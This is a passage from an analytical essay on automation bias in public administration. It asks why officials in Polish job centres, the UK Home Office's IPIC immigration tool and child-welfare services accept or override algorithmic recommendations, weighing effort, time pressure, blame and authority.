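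The obstacles to overriding do not explain the differences in override rates between the three settings very well. Spanish officers had to give reasons and overrode about 5 per cent of the levels. Allegheny staff needed a supervisor's approval and overrode 34 per cent of the mandatory labels. Participants in the Dutch survey faced no obstacle and went against the scores about 90 per cent of the time. If the obstacles mattered most, the override rate should be lower in Allegheny than in Spain, assuming that approval is harder to get than a reason is to write.

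How often people had evidence against the recommendation may matter more than effort. VioGén's level came from the officer's own answers, so it would seldom have conflicted with what the officer knew. The Allegheny score came from administrative records, while staff had also heard the call. In the Dutch survey, the researchers gave every participant evidence that conflicted with the recommendation. The settings differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't rule out an effect of effort in any of them. An office also can't judge how hard its screen makes overriding by comparing its override rate with another office's.

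## Interviews and internal documents from public offices

Override rates show what officials did with recommendations but not why. Interviews, recorded discussions and internal manuals can provide some of the reasons, although officials may not know why they accept a recommendation, or may not want to admit the reason.

### Sorting unemployed people in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, or profiles. The centres couldn't afford to help everyone, and the labour ministry hoped that profiling would match help to people's needs and give better value for money.

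AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, reports that the program calculated a score from 24 pieces of information about each person. Clerks collected eight of these at registration, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment. The rest came from an interview in which the clerk picked the closest answer to each question from a list. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 possible answers. The score determined the person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for.

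| Profile | Share of unemployed people | Typical circumstances | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 to 5 per cent | Qualified, active and likely to find work fairly quickly | Limited, such as training vouchers or money to start a business |
| II | About two thirds | Short of skills or education, but with reasonable prospects | The widest range, and most of the money |
| III | About 30 per cent | Serious difficulties such as chronic illness, disability or addiction | Very little in practice |

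A higher profile number could be an advantage. People in profile III did not have to look for work, whereas people in profile II could lose their entitlements if they failed to cooperate. Registration also brought free health insurance, so someone who had registered mainly for the insurance might prefer profile III.

Clerks could reject the computer's result, but according to early statistics they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. AlgorithmWatch gives lack of time as the main reason and adds that clerks feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. If these reasons came from the clerks themselves, they may be incomplete, because a clerk would probably rather say she had no time than say she didn't want to make the effort.

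It is only partly clear how much work it took a clerk to change a profile. In 2014 the ministry produced a report whose title translates as "Reasons for changing the profile of assistance", based on qualitative data from that year's profiling. Clerks therefore probably recorded reasons for at least some changes, perhaps in their own words. The title doesn't establish whether they had to give a reason, how long it had to be, or whether they also needed one to accept a profile. So the low override rate can't be attributed to the work of giving reasons.

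Excessive trust in the program is unlikely to explain why clerks were reluctant to override it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study how clerks supervised the program, and found that they were critical of it despite this reluctance. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44 per cent of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

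The clerks had some reason to criticize the system. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that it was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III, where they could expect little help. This suggests that clerks accepted some profiles they should have changed, but doesn't show which ones. The government decided to abolish the system after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it in 2018, but the Tribunal ruled on who had the power to decide what data the program used and did not assess whether the profiles were right.

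### Changing the answers instead of the profile

Clerks also influenced profiles without refusing them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe hidden ways of working around the program, and AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks adjusted some decisions to suit the unemployed person. A clerk could do this by choosing a different answer from the list during the interview. Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights foundation, obtained the questions and scoring rules after a court dispute and published them. Some unemployed people then used them to work out which answers led to which profile.

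The official count would miss all of this. Suppose clerks dealt with 1,000 people, openly changed nine profiles, and obtained another 40 by choosing their answers with the result in mind. The override rate would be 0.9 per cent, although they had changed the outcome for 4.9 per cent of people. (The 40 is invented, since nobody knows how common the practice was.)

A clerk who picks an answer to get a particular profile has thought about the case and disagrees with the likely result. She also avoids having to write a reason and leaves nothing for a supervisor to question, so these workarounds don't show whether she wanted to avoid the writing or the supervisor. They do show that a clerk who never refused a profile may still have thought about her cases.

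### Differences between Polish job centres

According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer effectively made the decision in many areas, while in others the profile was only one part of a broader assessment. All the centres used the same system, so screen design alone can't explain the difference. Caseloads may be part of the explanation, since they could leave clerks in one town with much less time than clerks in another. Managers may also have differed in how they treated clerks who changed a profile.

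The ministry presented the profile as advice and gave clerks the final say, but it also wanted job centres to make more standardised decisions. A clerk who often overrode the program might therefore be using her judgment as intended, or undermining the purpose of the reform. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska identify this ambiguity as one influence on clerks, along with electronic surveillance, local management, working conditions and clerks' own sense of responsibility.

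Sztandar-Sztanderska developed the argument in a 2025 article, *How Context Matters*. The article argues that research on over-reliance had focused on people's cognitive limitations and had not systematically investigated their circumstances at work. It uses the Polish case to group those circumstances into four kinds, related to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

This is a fair criticism of the experiments, most of which gave participants no manager and no caseload. But many of these circumstances could act through effort. A heavy caseload makes each check more of a burden, and better training could make it easier to spot a wrong profile. A manager who wants to discuss every change adds to the effort of justifying one. In such cases, office conditions make checking or overriding hard, and the clerk defers to avoid the effort. The two explanations compete only where office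 conditions would lead clerks to defer even if checking and overriding were easy, as when a manager tells them that the computer's result is final.

The evidence about Poland also comes from a small group of researchers. Niklas and Sztandar-Sztanderska co-wrote a report on the system in 2015, so their later accounts are not fully independent of each other.

### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The invented immigration caseworker's screen resembles that of Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool the UK Home Office uses to recommend people for immigration enforcement steps, such as preparation for removal from the country or detention when they report to the authorities. The Home Office first piloted it in 2016. The campaign group Privacy International later obtained training manuals, with many passages blacked out, through a freedom of information request. The group's *Submissions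 to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025) describes what these and other documents show.

A manager assigns recommendations to a group of caseworkers. In removal cases, a caseworker sees tabs on the person's documents, family, vulnerability and any barriers to removal. Under the manual, she should also consult the main case databases. She can then accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold. She has to give a reason for rejecting it but not for accepting it.

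For removals, she chooses the reason from a menu headed "why do you want to reject this case". The Home Office blacked out all the options except "reason not listed". She can add an explanation in a separate, optional box. After rejecting a recommendation, she must also update other databases so that the program doesn't recommend the same person again. According to the manual, the reasons help the Home Office find problems in its rules and data.

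Privacy International calls features like these "design nudges" that encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Its *Automating the hostile environment* had made a similar argument in 2024, asking what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from approving recommendations automatically when rejecting one takes more work.

The manuals also give caseworkers five days to change an accepted recommendation and 20 days to change a rejected one, at least for removals and several other uses. Privacy International lists this difference among the features that favour acceptance. If a new letter arrives in the second week, a caseworker can still change a rejection but not an acceptance. But the shorter deadline doesn't make accepting a recommendation any easier, and a caseworker who never checks the file won't use the extra days.

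### Which choice takes more work

Choosing from a menu probably takes much less effort than filling in a text box. The invented caseworker in the earlier example stopped checking only when the effort of justifying an override exceeded 5 units. If a menu took half a unit, it would hardly affect her decision to check. Updating the databases might matter more.

But accepting a recommendation also creates work. The Home Office says staff still have to enter an accepted action in the main casework system before it can happen. If the recommendation is for someone to report to the authorities digitally, the caseworker who accepts it must then set up the reporting herself, according to the manual.

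The earlier formula can include this work if a stands for all the extra work after an acceptance and j for all the extra work after a rejection. With the other numbers unchanged, the caseworker checks a recommendation when doing so is worth more to her than the 2 units of effort it takes.

| Work after accepting (a) | Work after rejecting (j) | Value of a check | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|
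| 0 | 0.5 (menu only) | 2.36 | Yes |
| 0 | 6.5 (menu and databases) | 1.88 | No |
| 6 | 6.5 | 2.36 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2.84 | Yes, if rejecting unread isn't an option |

In the second row, she stops checking because of the requirements that follow a rejection. In the third row, accepting takes nearly as much work, so she checks again. In the last row, accepting takes more work than rejecting, and she may be tempted to reject recommendations without reading the file. If wrongly rejecting a sound recommendation is a loss of only 3 to her, rejecting everything unread gives an average loss of 3.2 per file, compared with 8.2 for checking first and 9 for accepting everything unread. The effort explanation would then predict too many rejections.

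The manuals therefore show that caseworkers have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They don't show which choice takes more work overall, and this may differ between removals, digital reporting and the tool's other uses.

Software might also reduce the work of agreeing with a recommendation. A related tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, recommended whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Caseworkers had to enter some of the data by hand, but the tool filled in information on the form that recorded the outcome. If a caseworker could keep that wording when she agreed but had to replace it when she disagreed, agreeing would take less work even if both decisions required a reason. The Home Office said it carried out 1,768 reviews in twelve weeks in 2023. It said it stopped using the tool that August because there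 was too little evidence that the tool made the work more efficient, though Privacy International cites a 2024 letter that still mentioned an automated recommendation.

### Missing acceptance rates

The Home Office could probably calculate how often caseworkers accept IPIC's recommendations. Managers can produce separate reports for each use of the tool, covering all activity over a week, a month or six months. The search function shows whether a caseworker accepted or rejected a recommendation and when its status changed. But the Home Office doesn't appear to have published acceptance rates, and without them there is no evidence that the menu has any effect.

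Interpreting the rates also requires knowing how many recommendations were wrong. The Home Office says it checks a random sample of data from the tool's rules every year. Those checks might provide an estimate if they compared recommendations with full case files.

Acceptance rates would also miss errors where the caseworker has no recommendation to accept or reject. The Home Office says IPIC saves staff time searching for the next case. A caseworker who relies on the tool for this may never see someone it wrongly left out, such as a person who should have been offered help to return voluntarily. This would be an omission error in Skitka's sense.

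### The Home Office's reply and the complaint

The Home Office disputes that IPIC makes decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2024) quotes it as saying that the tool applies fixed rules to suggest which immigration action staff should consider next. The Home Office says that staff review every recommendation, that it encourages them to reject unsuitable ones, and that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them.

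Having no target for acceptances doesn't fully answer Privacy International's point about pressure. An office can still expect caseworkers to get through a certain number of files, which would leave them less time to check. Privacy International's 2024 article mentions "punishing targets" but doesn't give figures.

The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of the tool, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents. It did not examine how caseworkers review recommendations in practice. It also noted that Privacy International's data protection arguments were mostly irrelevant to that question.

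Privacy International made those arguments in a separate complaint to the ICO on 18 August 2025. The complaint claims, among other things, that human review may be so limited in some cases that the decisions are legally automated. It asks the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using the two tools to process personal data. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was investigating. At the end of May 2026, the group's page about the case, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, listed no outcome.

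### Officials who keep their own judgment

In interviews, staff in children's services showed little sign of routinely deferring to automated tools. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners at four sites in Britain and the United States. Some used a dashboard that flagged children whose records met fixed criteria, and others used a risk score for reports of abuse. The rest were due to use a tool that wrote two-page summaries of a child's history. Each interview lasted about an hour, and Snow also asked the practitioners how they would handle three realistic cases.

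Nine of the 13 said they combined the tool's output with their own judgment, which Snow calls *artificing*. Five ignored the tool, and one deferred to it. (Two people fell into more than one group.)

The person who deferred had said that the number of flags wouldn't decide a case for her. Snow then described a child whom this person knew and wasn't worried about, but who had five flags on the dashboard, and she said she would investigate immediately. Snow suggests that she may have been avoiding risk rather than trusting the tool. Nobody closed a case against their own judgment because of a low score, which Snow notes would be a clearer example of deference.

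This pattern fits a fear of missing abuse better than a dislike of effort. Closing a case takes less work than investigating it, so people who wanted to save effort should have welcomed low scores. In another of Snow's cases, the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from poor school attendance. Several practitioners said they would treat his case with more caution despite this rating, because the office had closed an almost identical case the week before and that child had turned out to be suffering abuse.

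Some practitioners also did extra work to make a tool useful. The British dashboard often showed old data. One woman used it to list the children who needed attention first, then gave other organisations two weeks to collect newer information before they met. A colleague stopped relying on it. She had once gone to a school to discuss a child it had flagged and learned that the child had died, and she felt that managers ignored her complaints about the data.

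Snow's interviews are weak evidence about how often officials defer. Five of the 13 people were not yet using the tool, and three of those five were in a group helping to introduce it. People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are, as the woman with the five flags seems to have done. Snow also gave the interviewees the important facts of each invented case, so they didn't have to search for anything, just as in Skitka's written scenarios.

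### What child-welfare workers said about scores

Recordings of real discussions avoid some of these problems. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing cases in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own decision, they were unlikely to change the decision. They said the two differed because the program gave too much weight to past events or particular risk factors, or lacked information about the family's circumstances.

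Ignoring middling scores saves effort, but it may also be sensible. Suppose half of all reports need an investigation. If a report with a middling score still has a 50 per cent chance of needing one, the score doesn't help the team decide, but a very high score that raises the chance to 85 per cent is a reason to investigate.

The way caseworkers dealt with disagreements is harder to judge. Eiermann and colleagues describe their explanations as rationalisations, and always being able to say that the program lacks context would also save a caseworker the effort of reconsidering her own view. But the program did lack some information the caseworkers had. To find out whether they were right to disregard it, researchers would have to check what later happened to the children in the disputed cases.

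The transcripts also record only what people said in front of colleagues. An official might not mention that a score changed her mind, or might confidently defend a decision after barely looking at the file. Even so, an official who has to discuss a case in a meeting can't simply accept a score. The team, like the Allegheny call staff, has already done much of the checking. Its independence therefore doesn't show that the immigration caseworker would open her folder.

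### Effort, time, blame and authority

The Polish clerks and the child-welfare workers both doubted their programs, but the clerks rarely overrode theirs openly, while the child-welfare workers seldom changed a decision to match a score. Lack of time could explain part of this contrast. AlgorithmWatch reports that the clerks were too busy to consider profiles in detail, whereas the child-welfare workers in Douglas County discussed their cases together. If mental effort causes over-reliance, we would expect the same contrast, because the child-welfare workers had already done much of the checking in their discussions. None of these studies varied the time available while keeping the work the same.

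The Home Office's records might help to separate lack of time from mental effort as causes of over-reliance. If caseworkers accepted recommendations more often in weeks when they had more files to get through, lack of time would be a likely cause. If they accepted them just as often in quiet weeks, the reason could instead be effort, habit or that the recommendations were usually right.

Fear of blame can lead officials either to accept a recommendation or to override it. A Polish clerk could get into trouble for changing a profile, so it was safer to accept it. A child-welfare worker may face far more criticism for missing abuse than for making an unnecessary visit, which makes investigating the safer choice even when the score is low. The cautious answers in Snow's interviews fit this, though the practitioners lost nothing by giving them.

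Officials may also accept a recommendation because they have lost authority, meaning that they can change the result on the screen but believe, perhaps correctly, that the decision is no longer theirs. In the Polish centres where the computer effectively decided, a clerk might have accepted every profile even if she had plenty of time and didn't have to write a reason for changing them. An easier way to check profiles wouldn't change this, though it would help a clerk who had skipped the check to save effort, because she would notice more errors and could correct them.

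The workarounds are a clue to which of these affected the Polish clerks. A clerk who changed an interview answer to get a different profile already disagreed with the one she expected, so the effort of checking can't have kept her from refusing it openly. She may have wanted to avoid writing a reason, attracting a supervisor's attention, or claiming an authority she doubted she had. If the ministry had dropped any requirement for a written reason but kept monitoring changes, and clerks had then begun to refuse profiles openly, having to write one would probably have been the obstacle.
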